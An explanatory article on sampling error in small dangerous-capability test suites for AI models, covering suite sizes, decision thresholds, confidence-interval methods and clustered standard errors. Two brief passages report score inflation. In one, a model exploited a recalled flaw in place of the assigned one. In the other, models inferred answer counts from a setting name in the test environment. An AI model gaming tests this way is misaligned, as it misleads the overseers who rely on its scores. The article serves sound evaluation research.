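# Small item counts and sampling error in dangerous-capability tests of AI models

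## The test suites, their size, and how a score becomes a decision

A dangerous-capability test measures whether an AI model can do things that would help someone cause serious harm, usually through hacking or biological weapons. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the goal as finding out whether a model has abilities that could raise risks to public safety and security. These developers run the tests before they release a model and publish the results in an accompanying report called a system card. If a model scores too high, the developer adds stronger safeguards and sometimes gives only vetted customers full access.

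Many of the tests are short. One hacking test has 22 challenges, and one virology test has two long tasks. A score from so few items is a rough estimate of what the model can do, because the developer might have got a different score by choosing other items or running the test again. The larger this error, the less anyone can conclude when a model scores close to a danger threshold or seems much better than its predecessor.

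### Two sample items

A test suite is a fixed set of items, each a single question, challenge or task, that measures one dangerous capability. In cybersecurity, the classic item is a capture-the-flag challenge, a format from hacking competitions. The model gets a command line on an isolated computer and a target program with a security hole, which it must exploit to get a secret string of characters called the flag. The model reads code, tries commands and reads their output, and it earns credit only if it produces the flag.

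Scores are trivial to compute but harder to interpret. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) examined how an OpenAI model failed such challenges. Most failures had little to do with hacking itself and happened because the model wasted time on slow commands or dropped a promising approach too early.

Biology items are more like exam questions. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs to write out laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that were not available online. The scientists then invented an error in carrying out the procedure, such as mixing a sample badly, and described the failed result. The model has to work out what went wrong and explain it in a short written answer. The suite is meant to test tacit knowledge, the hands-on know-how that is rarely written down. OpenAI suspects that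 a lack of this knowledge is one of the main barriers to a novice making a known biological weapon.

### How large the suites are

Most of the counts below come from two September 2026 system cards, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* and Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1. Outside testers, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the security lab Irregular, built or ran some of the suites. For Google, the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists three sets of capture-the-flag challenges, from undergraduate to professional level, and a separate benchmark of eight challenges.

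| Suite | Items | What earns credit | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology tasks | 2 | Score from 0 to 1 for the whole task | Anthropic: known biological weapons |
| DNA synthesis screening test | 10 target pathogens | Meeting five criteria for a target | Anthropic: known biological weapons |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | Right choice among four answers | OpenAI: laboratory help for novices |
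| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 | Correct short answer | OpenAI: laboratory help for novices |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 (52 procedures, three questions each) | Correct short answer | OpenAI: laboratory help for novices |
| SecureBio virology troubleshooting | 322 | Picking every true statement and no false one | OpenAI: laboratory help for novices |
| Key skills benchmark | 8 | Solving the challenge | Google, per the Future of Life Institute: help for human attackers |
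| CyScenarioBench | 10 | Solving the challenge; average success also reported | Irregular, for OpenAI: long attacks |
| Atomic Challenges | 22 | Solving the challenge; average success also reported | Irregular, for OpenAI: single attack skills |
| Sandbox Bench | 22 | Recovering the flag | OpenAI: breaking out of containment software |
| ExploitBench | 41 | Share of 16 checked steps, pooled over five attempts | OpenAI: attacks on a browser component |
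| SEC-bench Pro | 183 | Demonstrating the target flaw | OpenAI: finding flaws |
| FrontierCyber | 226 | Solving the challenge | Irregular, for OpenAI: attacks on real products |
| SRE-Bench | 262 (from 19 programs) | Meeting all six objectives | OpenAI: analysing software without its source code |
| ExploitGym | 869 | Recovering the flag through the intended flaw | OpenAI: turning known flaws into attacks |

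Anthropic also runs ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and it uses SecureBio's virology questions, which it calls the Virology Capabilities Test. Tests of whether a model can do AI research are generally no bigger. OpenAI has one with 41 bugs from its own experiments and another with 12 small training projects.

Eight of the fifteen suites in the table hold 60 items or fewer. One item is worth 10 percentage points of the score in a suite of ten, 4.5 points in a suite of 22, and about a tenth of a point in ExploitGym. Most of the large suites are in cybersecurity, where known software flaws supply ready-made items and a computer can do much of the marking, but nothing comparable exists for laboratory mishaps.

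### Why they stay small

Expert time is the first constraint on the size of a test suite. Wallace and colleagues report that scientists submitted more than 100 procedures for TroubleshootingBench, and that OpenAI kept 52 after a round of review by other experts. One person with a doctorate had to write each procedure, and another had to read it.

People then have to take the test, because a model's score is hard to interpret without a human score to compare it with. OpenAI had 19 scientists take ProtocolQA and 12 take TroubleshootingBench. The 12 answered only one question per procedure, 52 in all. A developer who doubles the number of items also doubles the cost of the human baseline, or leaves half the items without one.

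Test items must also be absent from the model's training data, which limits the supply further. A model trained on an item may recall the answer instead of working it out, and OpenAI found its Astra model doing something similar on ExploitBench. Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, but it recalled a different published flaw in the same software and exploited that one. OpenAI warns that Astra's perfect score on the suite may therefore be inflated. It responded with a second version of the test containing only flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's training data ended. That version can draw on only three months of disclosures.

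Running an item can also take a lot of time and computing power. In one Anthropic test, which involves predicting whether modified virus shells will assemble, each attempt can use up to 24 hours, a high-end graphics processor and two million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Anthropic made eight attempts under each of five conditions, or 40 for a single model. OpenAI's trials on real, well-defended software take even longer. OpenAI describes two such targets, a browser and an operating-system kernel. Astra needed 29 hours to break into a build of the browser that turned out to lack some of its normal protections, and 12 more to adapt the attack to the official release. Human experts supervised throughout.

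Developers retire a suite once every new model solves nearly all of it, because its scores no longer distinguish between models. OpenAI has dropped its internal capture-the-flag set and another hacking benchmark for this reason, and is considering dropping two of its four wet-lab suites. It also retired a protein-binding test, partly because of a defect that let some versions of the model work out how many answers were correct from the name of a setting in the test environment. After each retirement, the developer has to go back to the experts for new and harder items, so a suite rarely has years to grow.

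### From score to decision

A threshold is the score or capability level at which a developer says a model is of concern or needs stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that each member firm has published a framework naming advanced cyber threats as a key risk, and that firms use evidence to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI's 60-question tacit-knowledge suite illustrates most of the steps between a single answer and that decision.

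The model answers a question, and a grader marks the answer right or wrong. One attempt at an item is called a run, though the word can also mean one pass through a whole suite. If an item has several runs, the developer usually averages them, and the score is the average over all items. Astra scored 63.33%, equal to 38 right answers out of 60. But OpenAI trained the model to refuse many biology questions, and a refusal doesn't show whether it knows the answer. OpenAI therefore also computes a cautious upper figure that counts every refusal as a success, which was 90%, or 54 out of 60. The threshold for this suite is 80%, the score a panel of experts would get by giving its members' most common answer to each question. Astra's score is below the threshold, but its upper figure is well above it, and OpenAI goes by the upper figure.

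Companies also choose the threshold that a score must reach. SecureBio gave its virology questions to 36 experts, who averaged 22.1%. Anthropic uses that average as its threshold, while OpenAI uses 31%, roughly the score that beats 80% of those experts. The choice made no difference in September, since both companies' models scored above 50%, but it could matter a good deal for a weaker model. Several newer tests of biological design have no human score. OpenAI based its thresholds for those tests on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and concedes that setting them is difficult.

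The developer then considers the suites together. Astra passed three of OpenAI's four wet-lab thresholds, but OpenAI thinks two of those three suites may no longer be informative. OpenAI decided to treat the model as "High" in biology as a precaution, meaning that it could give meaningful help to a novice, and added that laboratory studies with human participants might still change that decision. The model passed none of the four design tests for the next level, "Critical", and OpenAI kept its safeguards at the "High" level.

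A model can pass a capability test without being judged to have reached the developer's threshold for dangerous capability. Mythos 5.1 exceeded a benchmark of notable capability on both automated tests that Anthropic ran relevant to novel biological weapons, but Anthropic still judged the model to be below its threshold for such weapons. The deciding evidence came from experts who had worked with the model and found that it had few original ideas and was prone to weak strategic judgement. Anthropic calls its automated tests necessary but not sufficient. The Future of Life Institute reports that one of Google's models set off an early-warning alert for cyber risk, but that Google held the model had not reached the capability level itself. Google DeepMind (2025) describes such early-warning tests as the base for a broader, "holistic" assessment.

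OpenAI also relied on both test results and expert assessments for its cyber decision on Astra. Before the release, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that together they meant it could not rule out the Critical level. The finished OpenAI card says that Astra has reached it. A model can qualify by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI's experts saw Astra break into a hardened browser and a hardened kernel, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. An average over test items cannot settle whether these results amount to "many" systems. As a result of the decision, OpenAI encrypted its stored copies of the model, isolated it more strictly and began monitoring all its tool use inside the company.

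Critics want the decision rule written down. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its November model falls short of the novel-weapons threshold, but complains that nobody outside the company can tell what higher score would have crossed it. The complaint is fair, because if no number triggers the decision, an outsider cannot estimate the chance that an unlucky choice of test items would reverse it.

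Expert judgements also come from small samples. Anthropic reports that when chemists rated how much help Mythos 5.1 gave them, on a scale from 0 to 4, two put it on a par with a knowledgeable specialist and a third gave it 0. The exercises that Mowshowitz quotes from the November card had 16 participants per scenario. Some decisions also depend on comparisons between models. Anthropic kept Claude Opus 5.5 in the same biological risk class as the earlier model partly because their results differed only modestly, according to its *System Card* (2026), published three weeks after the Mythos 5.1 card. The strength of that argument depends on how well the tests can detect a difference.

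### Three ways for a score to go wrong

Behind every score lies a quantity that nobody can observe. The true rate is the share a model would solve of all the items that could have been written for the same capability, over endless runs. The gap between the measured score and the true rate is the sampling error. (A suite can also measure the wrong thing. Anthropic doubts that its DNA screening test says much about whether a design would work in biology, and no number of extra items would cure that.)

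Part of the gap comes from which items ended up in the suite. In Sandbox Bench, Astra broke four of the five targets that run code, five of the fourteen that read files and one of the three that filter outgoing traffic, for a total of 10 out of 22, or 45%. If OpenAI had happened to find fourteen targets that run code and five that read files, the same model with the same success rates would have broken about 14 out of 22, or 64%.

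Items can also come in clusters. SRE-Bench has 262 items but only 19 underlying programs, or about 14 items per program. A model that has solved one version of a program is more likely to solve the others, so the suite provides less information than 262 independent items would. The same is true of TroubleshootingBench, which has three questions per procedure.

The rest comes from variation between runs. A model can solve an item in one run and fail it in the next, because it picks its words partly at random and a long task gives it many chances to go wrong. On CyScenarioBench, Astra solved nine of the ten challenges at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. In Anthropic's test of predicting how RNA sequences behave, one of Mythos 5.1's eight attempts beat the best human score on record, although its average did not. If Anthropic had run only that attempt, the model would have seemed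 better than everyone who had taken the test.

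## Confidence intervals when there are only tens of items

The usual way to quantify sampling error is to treat the test items as flips of a biased coin. Suppose a developer draws 40 items at random from all the items anyone could have written for a capability, and runs the model once on each. If the model's true success rate is p, each draw has a chance p of producing a solved item. This holds even if the items differ in difficulty, because they are drawn at random. The number of solved items then follows a binomial distribution.

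### The standard error of a pass rate

Count a solved item as 1 and a failed item as 0, so that the average value of an item is p. Its variance, the average squared distance from that average, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Variances of independent items add up, so the number solved out of n has a variance of np(1 − p). Dividing that number by n to get a score divides the variance by n². The standard error is the square root of what remains:

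standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Testers don't know p, the model's true success rate, so they use the observed score in its place. For a model that solves 20 of 40 items, the estimated standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40) = 0.079, or about 8 percentage points.

Confidence intervals are usually calculated from standard errors using the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell-shaped normal curve. About 95% of the curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre, so a 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For a score of 20 out of 40, the interval is 34.5% to 65.5%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives this formula, known as the Wald interval, for tests of language models in general.

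The 95% describes the method. If a developer repeatedly wrote a new suite and computed an interval from each one, about 95 in 100 of those intervals should contain the true rate. People often misread the 95% as the chance that one particular interval contains the true rate.

| Items | Standard error at a score of 50% | Wald interval at 50% | Wald interval at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 points | 19% to 81% | 71% to 109% |
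| 40 | 7.9 points | 35% to 65% | 81% to 99% |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 40% to 60% | 84% to 96% |
| 300 | 2.9 points | 44% to 56% | 87% to 93% |

The 109% is what the formula gives, and it is a first sign of trouble with small suites.

The width of a confidence interval shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items. A 95% interval that extends 5 points either side of a score of 50% requires about 385 items, and of the fifteen suites tabulated earlier, only ExploitGym is that large. Astra scored 45% on Sandbox Bench (10 out of 22), which gives a 95% Wald interval of 25% to 66%, so Astra might be able to break anywhere from a quarter to two-thirds of such targets.

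Even these intervals may be too narrow. The formula holds only for independent items, and items that share a source need a clustered standard error, which is usually larger. Buran and Čadek report in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations often vary more than the binomial model predicts, especially when the model works as an agent. Most hacking suites test models as agents.

### Where the textbook interval breaks

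Suppose a model solves 10 items out of 10. The observed score is 1, so the standard error is √(1 × 0 / 10) = 0, and the Wald interval runs from 100% to 100%. Taken literally, this means the model's true solve rate is exactly 100%, but a model with a true rate of 80% would also solve all 10 items about 11% of the time. The interval also has zero width at 0 out of 10, the score a developer hopes for when trying to rule out a capability.

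Scores near 0% or 100% can also produce intervals that run past the end of the scale. At 8 out of 10, the upper limit is already 105%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show both failures on real results in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* ("CLT" is the central limit theorem). Their examples include a 20-question test in which a model must spell out strings of letters by calling a separate tool for each letter, and a mathematics competition with 15 problems. On both, some models' intervals shrink to a point and others run past the end of the scale.

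Substituting the observed score for the true rate in the standard error formula can make the interval too narrow. If a model scores too close to 100% by luck, the calculated standard error is too small, so the interval is narrowest when the score is furthest off. With thousands of items, the observed score is close enough to the true rate for this not to matter, but with ten it can be far away.

### The Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Jeffreys intervals

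The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, keeps the bell curve but avoids the substitution. It consists of every candidate true rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error computed from p itself. For 10 out of 10, a candidate survives if 1 − p is no more than 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/10), which works out at any p of 72% or more. In general, with s for the observed score and z for 1.96, the limits are the two solutions of a quadratic equation:

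( s + z²/2n ± z √( s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

The centre of this interval is a little closer to 50% than the score is, as if the tester had added about two successes and two failures to the results. That shift keeps the limits between 0 and 100%.

Clopper and Pearson's interval of 1934 does without the bell curve and uses binomial probabilities directly, which is why it is known as the exact interval. If the model solved k of n items, the limits are the rates that satisfy two conditions:

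- At the lower limit, the chance of solving k or more items is 2.5%.
- At the upper limit, the chance of solving k or fewer items is 2.5%.

When a model solves 10 out of 10 items, the lower limit is the success rate p at which ten successes in a row would have a 2.5% chance. Solving p¹⁰ = 0.025 gives p = 69%. The upper limit is 100%, because there is no rate at which ten or fewer successes out of ten is unlikely. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. Because the number of solved items can only be a whole number, they usually contain it more than 95% of the time and are wider than necessary.

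The Jeffreys interval comes from Bayesian statistics, in which the tester starts with a probability distribution over the possible true rates (the prior) and updates it with the results. For pass rates the convenient choice is a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters. The update is simple addition: a Beta(a, b) prior followed by k successes and n − k failures becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k). The Jeffreys prior is Beta(½, ½), so the interval, as *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (2025) also defines it, is

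the 2.5% and 97.5% points of Beta( k + ½, n − k + ½ )

For 10 out of 10, the lower limit is 78%. The upper limit is just below 100%, and statisticians conventionally round it up. People want to say that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying inside the interval, and a Bayesian interval lets them say so if they accept the prior.

| Method | 5 of 10 solved | 20 of 40 solved | 10 of 10 solved |
|---|---|---|---|
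| Wald | 19.0% to 81.0% | 34.5% to 65.5% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 23.7% to 76.3% | 35.2% to 64.8% | 72.2% to 100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 18.7% to 81.3% | 33.8% to 66.2% | 69.2% to 100% |
| Jeffreys | 22.4% to 77.6% | 35.0% to 65.0% | 78.3% to 100% |

The choice of method hardly matters for a score of 20 out of 40, but for 10 out of 10 the three better methods differ by up to 9 points. Much of that difference comes from the choice of prior. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which treats every true rate as equally likely before the test. With this prior, the lower limit for 10 out of 10 is 71.5%, almost 7 points below the limit under the Jeffreys prior. For 20 out of 40, the limits under the two priors differ by no more than about a tenth of a point. Reports that give a Bayesian interval for a ten-item suite should therefore name the prior.

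### How often each interval misses

Researchers judge an interval method by its coverage, the share of samples in which the interval contains the true rate. They measure coverage by simulation because they don't know the true rate otherwise. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true rates uniformly at random between 0 and 100%. For each rate, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), for 80,000 sets in total. They repeated the simulation five times with new random numbers, and the measured coverage barely changed. They also tried the bootstrap, a popular method that resamples the observed results thousands of times and uses the spread of the resampled scores as the interval.

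The Wald and bootstrap intervals fell short of their stated coverage. With 100 items, the 95% Wald interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. This modest shortfall grows quickly as the number of items falls. Some of it follows from the design of the simulation. If all true rates are equally likely, so are all scores, and with ten items two of the eleven possible scores (0 and 10) produce a zero-width interval that can't contain the true rate, so coverage can't exceed 82%. With three items, the limit is 50%.

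The Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to their stated coverage even at the small sizes. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of them for a single model's score on independent items, and consider Clopper-Pearson too wide for everyday use. They don't name a number of items above which the Wald interval is safe, because that depends on the case, though they warn against it in their full title for fewer than "a few hundred datapoints". Thirteen of the fifteen dangerous-capability suites have fewer than 300 items.

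Their simulation drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that their Bayesian method uses as its prior, which favors that method. They therefore reran it with true rates clustered around 17%, 50% or 83%. The Bayesian intervals then became too wide in small samples. In a safety test, this error is preferable to overly narrow intervals, and it shrank as items were added.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) is a newer comparison that measures the shortfall at more sample sizes. It presents evalstats, a free software package that picks an interval method automatically, and the simulations used to decide which method it picks. The simulations for pass-or-fail scores used twelve true rates between 2% and 98%, with 2,000 simulated samples for each combination of rate and sample size. A second set drew random subsets from real models' results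 on large benchmarks and treated the average over the full benchmark as the true rate.

| Coverage of a 95% interval | 15 items | 30 items | 50 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald, simulated results | 69.1% | 80.3% | 87.5% | 91.3% |
| Wald, subsets of real benchmarks | 84.9% | 90.7% | 92.9% | 94.9% |
| Wilson, simulated results | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 94.6% |
| Jeffreys, simulated results | 96.3% | 95.0% | 94.7% | 95.1% |

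The simulated Wald figures are so poor partly because seven of the twelve true rates lie within 10 points of 0 or 100%. A model with a true rate of 2% fails all 15 items about 74% of the time, and the Wald interval is then the single point 0. The shortfall in coverage is smaller on the subsets of real benchmarks, but at 15 items the interval still misses three times as often as it should. The harsher simulation is relevant to dangerous-capability suites because weak models can score near 0% on them and strong models near 100%.

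Arawjo also ranks the methods by a single penalty that combines the width of an interval with the size of its misses. On the simulated results, Jeffreys had the lowest penalty at 0.239, then Wilson at 0.244, Clopper-Pearson at 0.248 and Wald at 0.441. Evalstats uses Wilson because Arawjo prefers not to mix Bayesian and non-Bayesian methods in one package. It also reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Under that rule, four of the fifteen suites would get no interval: the two long-form virology tasks, Anthropic's DNA synthesis screening test, Google's key skills benchmark and CyScenarioBench.

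*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) examines coverage across many item counts and true rates, and finds that the Wilson interval's coverage is lowest, at 89%, with 11 items and a true rate of 95%. A model with that true rate solves nine or fewer items about one time in ten, and the interval then misses the true rate, because even with nine solved its upper limit is only 94.9%. The paper favors the Agresti-Coull interval, which is closely related but slightly wider, and whose coverage never fell below 92.5%.

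Even so, the Wilson interval seems to be becoming the default. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), an audit of benchmark tasks, uses it because the task groups are small and many rates are close to zero. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) proposes it for computer-use agents, including cases with as few as three attempts.

For most purposes, replacing Wald matters far more than which replacement is used. Clopper-Pearson is still useful when a developer wants to claim that a model falls below some dangerous level. Its intervals are slightly wide, but that is acceptable in this case because their coverage never drops below 95%. In Arawjo's worst combination, coverage fell to 90.8% for Wilson and 89.0% for Jeffreys.

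### What the items are a sample of

All these intervals assume that the developer draws items at random. Miller explicitly assumes that the questions in a test come from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population of questions. This assumption lets a tester generalize from the particular questions to the underlying skill. It is natural for school arithmetic, where anyone could generate another thousand problems of the same kind.

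Confidence intervals usually treat test items as a random sample, which is harder to defend for dangerous capabilities because nobody draws those items at random. OpenAI picked its 52 laboratory procedures from a larger pool, and hacking suites favour known flaws that a computer can check. Because developers retire the suites that models have solved, the remaining items are probably harder than the full range of tasks the capability covers. *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models* (2026) argues more generally that a fixed set of tasks is a poor basis for conclusions about anything outside it.

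A confidence interval doesn't measure the error from an unrepresentative mix of targets, and adding items in the same proportions doesn't reduce that error. With only 22 targets in Sandbox Bench, the interval around Astra's 45% is wide enough to include the 64% that a different mix would have given. If OpenAI built 2,200 targets in the original proportions and Astra again broke 45% of them, the interval would shrink to between 43% and 48%. If the other mix were closer to what attackers meet in practice, this narrower interval would exclude the more realistic figure of 64%.

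One reply is to settle for a smaller population, the items that the same developers would have produced if they had repeated the process. OpenAI could have recruited other scientists for TroubleshootingBench, given them the same instructions and received 52 different procedures. The interval estimates how much the score might have changed with those different items, which is worth knowing even if the procedures don't represent all laboratory work.

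Deliberate selection can make a score more stable than the formula suggests, though often only slightly, because fixing the mix of items removes one source of chance. If OpenAI always kept the number of targets of each type fixed in Sandbox Bench, the standard error of Astra's score would fall from 10.6 points to 9.8. A claim about the capability in general is also subject to error from unrepresentative items, so the interval shows roughly the minimum uncertainty in such a claim.

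The other reply is to treat the fixed set of items as the standard, as an examiner does with a driving test, rather than as a sample from a larger population. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, estimates benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy separately. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance across a broader population of similar ones, according to a summary by the trade news site Executive Gov.

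If benchmark accuracy is the target, the choice of items contributes no error and only the variation between runs remains, so the binomial interval is too wide. Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of solving an item is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the items. A third of the variance of a single-run score comes from the choice of items and two-thirds from the runs. For a score of 20 out of 40, removing the variance due to item choice narrows the Wald interval from 35–65% to about 37–63%. If a model always solves the same 20 items and always fails the others, its score on the fixed set has no sampling error.

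The right interval depends on the claim. "Astra broke 45% of the targets in Sandbox Bench" describes a fixed set, but "Astra can break out of containment software about half the time" also covers targets that OpenAI never built, so it needs at least the wider interval. Most developers' thresholds are of the second kind, since they refer to help for real novices or attacks on real systems. A company could remove the error due to the choice of items from the calculation by defining its threshold as a score on one particular suite, but it would then have to explain why a score on those particular 22 or 60 items marks the point at which a model becomes dangerous.

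## Items that come in groups

The binomial formula assumes that items are independent, but test developers tend to collect them in batches. A scientist can write three questions about one laboratory procedure, and one hacking competition can supply a dozen challenges. The ordinary standard error is too small for such clusters, because a model that can't follow a procedure will probably miss all three questions about it.

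TroubleshootingBench is a mild case, with three questions per procedure. A DNA design test that OpenAI has since retired had 550 tasks, made up of 50 prompts for each of 11 gene-regulating proteins. All 41 flaws in ExploitBench are in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Chrome, so a model that knows V8 well has an advantage on every one.

The steps of a single attack depend on each other even more. For each ExploitBench flaw, OpenAI checks 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to taking control of the program, and a model that fails the early steps is unlikely to pass the later ones. This gives 656 results, but OpenAI calculates a percentage for each flaw and then averages the 41 percentages. An error bar should also be based on 41 results. Pooling repeated measurements of one unit as if they were independent is an old mistake. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing models' cultural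 values, recounts that the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert named it "sacrificial pseudoreplication".

### Miller's clustered standard error

Miller corrects for clusters by adding one term to the ordinary standard error:

clustered standard error = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ_c Σ_i Σ_j≠i (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) )

SE is the ordinary standard error, n the number of items and s̄ the overall score. The score on item i of cluster c is s_ic, which is 1 for a solved item and 0 for a failed one. The three sums run over every cluster, every item in it and every other item in the same cluster, so they cover all pairs of items that share a source. The formula leaves out pairs from different clusters because it assumes that the clusters are independent draws.

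Each pair of items in a cluster contributes the product of the two items' deviations from the overall score. If the model scores 40%, a pair with both items solved contributes 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, a pair with both failed contributes 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and a split pair contributes −0.24. If the items are unrelated, these contributions cancel out on average, and only the ordinary standard error remains. If the model tends to solve or fail whole clusters, too few pairs are split to cancel the rest, and the standard error grows.

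Suppose two models each solve 62 of the 156 questions in TroubleshootingBench, or 39.7%, but in different patterns:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures with no question solved | 11 | 21 |
| Procedures with one solved | 23 | 12 |
| Procedures with two solved | 15 | 7 |
| Procedures with all three solved | 3 | 12 |
| Ordinary standard error | 3.9 points | 3.9 points |
| Clustered standard error | 3.9 points | 5.5 points |

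Model A's pattern is about what chance would produce if the three questions were unrelated. Model B gets all three questions right or all three wrong on 33 of the 52 procedures, so its score depends much more on which procedures the scientists happened to write down.

### The design effect and the effective number of items

Miller's formula requires the result on every item, which outsiders rarely have. A simpler correction needs only the cluster size m and the correlation r between items in the same cluster. *GYROval* credits this correction to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. The correlation is 0 for unrelated items and 1 for items that a model always solves or fails together.

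design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

This follows from Miller's formula if all clusters are the same size. The triple sum then has n(m − 1) terms, which average r × p(1 − p). Dividing the sum by n² and adding the ordinary variance, p(1 − p)/n, gives the ordinary variance times the design effect, so the standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective number of items, which is how many independent items would give an equally precise estimate.

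For TroubleshootingBench, m is 3. If r is 0.5, the design effect is 2, so the 156 questions give as much information as 78 independent ones. At a score of 40%, the standard error rises from 3.9 to 5.5 points. Astra scored 48.4% on this suite, and OpenAI set the threshold at 36.4%. Treated as a single run, Astra's score has a 95% Wald interval of 41% to 56% if the questions are independent and 37% to 60% if r is 0.5. With r at 0.5, the lower limit is less than a point above the threshold, although OpenAI's refusal-adjusted score of 63% is well above it.

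The table gives the effective number of items for four suites at different correlations. One of the suites is Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges from four competitions. The figures are calculated as if the clusters within a suite were equal in size. Uneven clusters would lower them.

| Suite | Items | Clusters | Worth at r = 0.1 | Worth at r = 0.5 | Worth at r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
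| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 52 procedures | 130 | 78 | 52 |
| SRE-Bench | 262 | 19 programs | 115 | 35 | 19 |
| DNA design (retired) | 550 | 11 proteins | 93 | 22 | 11 |
| Cybench | 40 | 4 competitions | 21 | 7 | 4 |

Even a weak correlation between items in the same cluster greatly reduces the effective sample size when clusters are large. At r = 0.1, the 550 DNA tasks are equivalent to fewer independent items than the 156 laboratory questions.

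The design effect is useful for planning a test and for reading a system card that gives only a total. Miller's formula is better when item-level results and plenty of clusters are available, because it takes the correlations from the data. It also works when some procedures have three nearly identical questions and others have three unrelated ones. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes this advantage over models that fit a single correlation to all clusters, and recommends comparing the two approaches to detect whether correlations differ between clusters.

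Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, advises against using the effective number of items in the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is defined for a whole number of independent trials. The effective number need not be whole; for TroubleshootingBench at r = 0.3, it is 97.5. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model instead, in which each cluster has its own success rate drawn from a beta distribution.

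### How strong the correlation is in practice

The r of 0.5 used above is only an assumption, and the measured values come from general tests of language models. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, reports that clustered standard errors on popular tests can be over three times as large as ordinary ones. Miller gives figures for three tests, and only DROP reaches that ratio:

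| Test | Items in a cluster share | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary error | Clustered error | Ratio | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | A passage of text | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 0.5 |
| RACE-H | A passage of text | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 0.1 |
| MGSM | A maths problem, in several languages | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 0.3 |

The last column, which is not in Miller's paper, comes from solving the design effect for r using the average cluster size. DROP has large clusters, with about 16 questions per passage, and a strong correlation within them, so its 9,622 questions give only as much precision as about 1,030 independent ones. The 3,498 questions in RACE-H give as much as about 2,900.

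TroubleshootingBench is closer in cluster size to RACE-H, which has 3.3 questions per passage. If the correlation within its clusters were also 0.1, the standard error at a 40% score would rise only to 4.3 points. But reading comprehension is a weak guide to laboratory work, where a model that has not learned a technique may miss every question that depends on it.

No measured correlation is known for a hacking or biology suite. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found none that reported how the results depended on each other. Developers could calculate r from results they already hold, so publishing it would take them very little work.

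Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured correlations between questions in the same subject on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The correlations are in the difference between two models' scores, and may not match those in the scores themselves. Across nine pairs of models with neighbouring ranks, the median correlation was 0.001. The highest was 0.036, which gave a design effect of 31.5 because each subject has about 859 questions. Reliably detecting the 6.6-point gap between the two models in that pair would take 13,621 questions, instead of the 432 needed if questions were independent.

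The answer also depends on how the questions are grouped. When Kotawala assigned questions to 14 groups at random, the correlation vanished, as it should. Grouping them by difficulty produced a stronger correlation than grouping by subject, but Kotawala had measured difficulty by how the same models scored, which nearly guarantees that result.

### When there are only four clusters

Anthropic advises clustering on the unit of randomization, which is whatever the developer drew independently. In TroubleshootingBench, that unit is the procedure, or the scientist if some scientists contributed several procedures.

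Hacking suites are harder to classify. *Cybench* (2024) took its challenges from professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) counts four competitions, while *HackWorld* (2025) counts five because it lists two editions of one competition separately. The 200 challenges in NYU CTF Bench, another public suite, all come from a single competition series, CSAW, according to *CyberEvolver* (2026).

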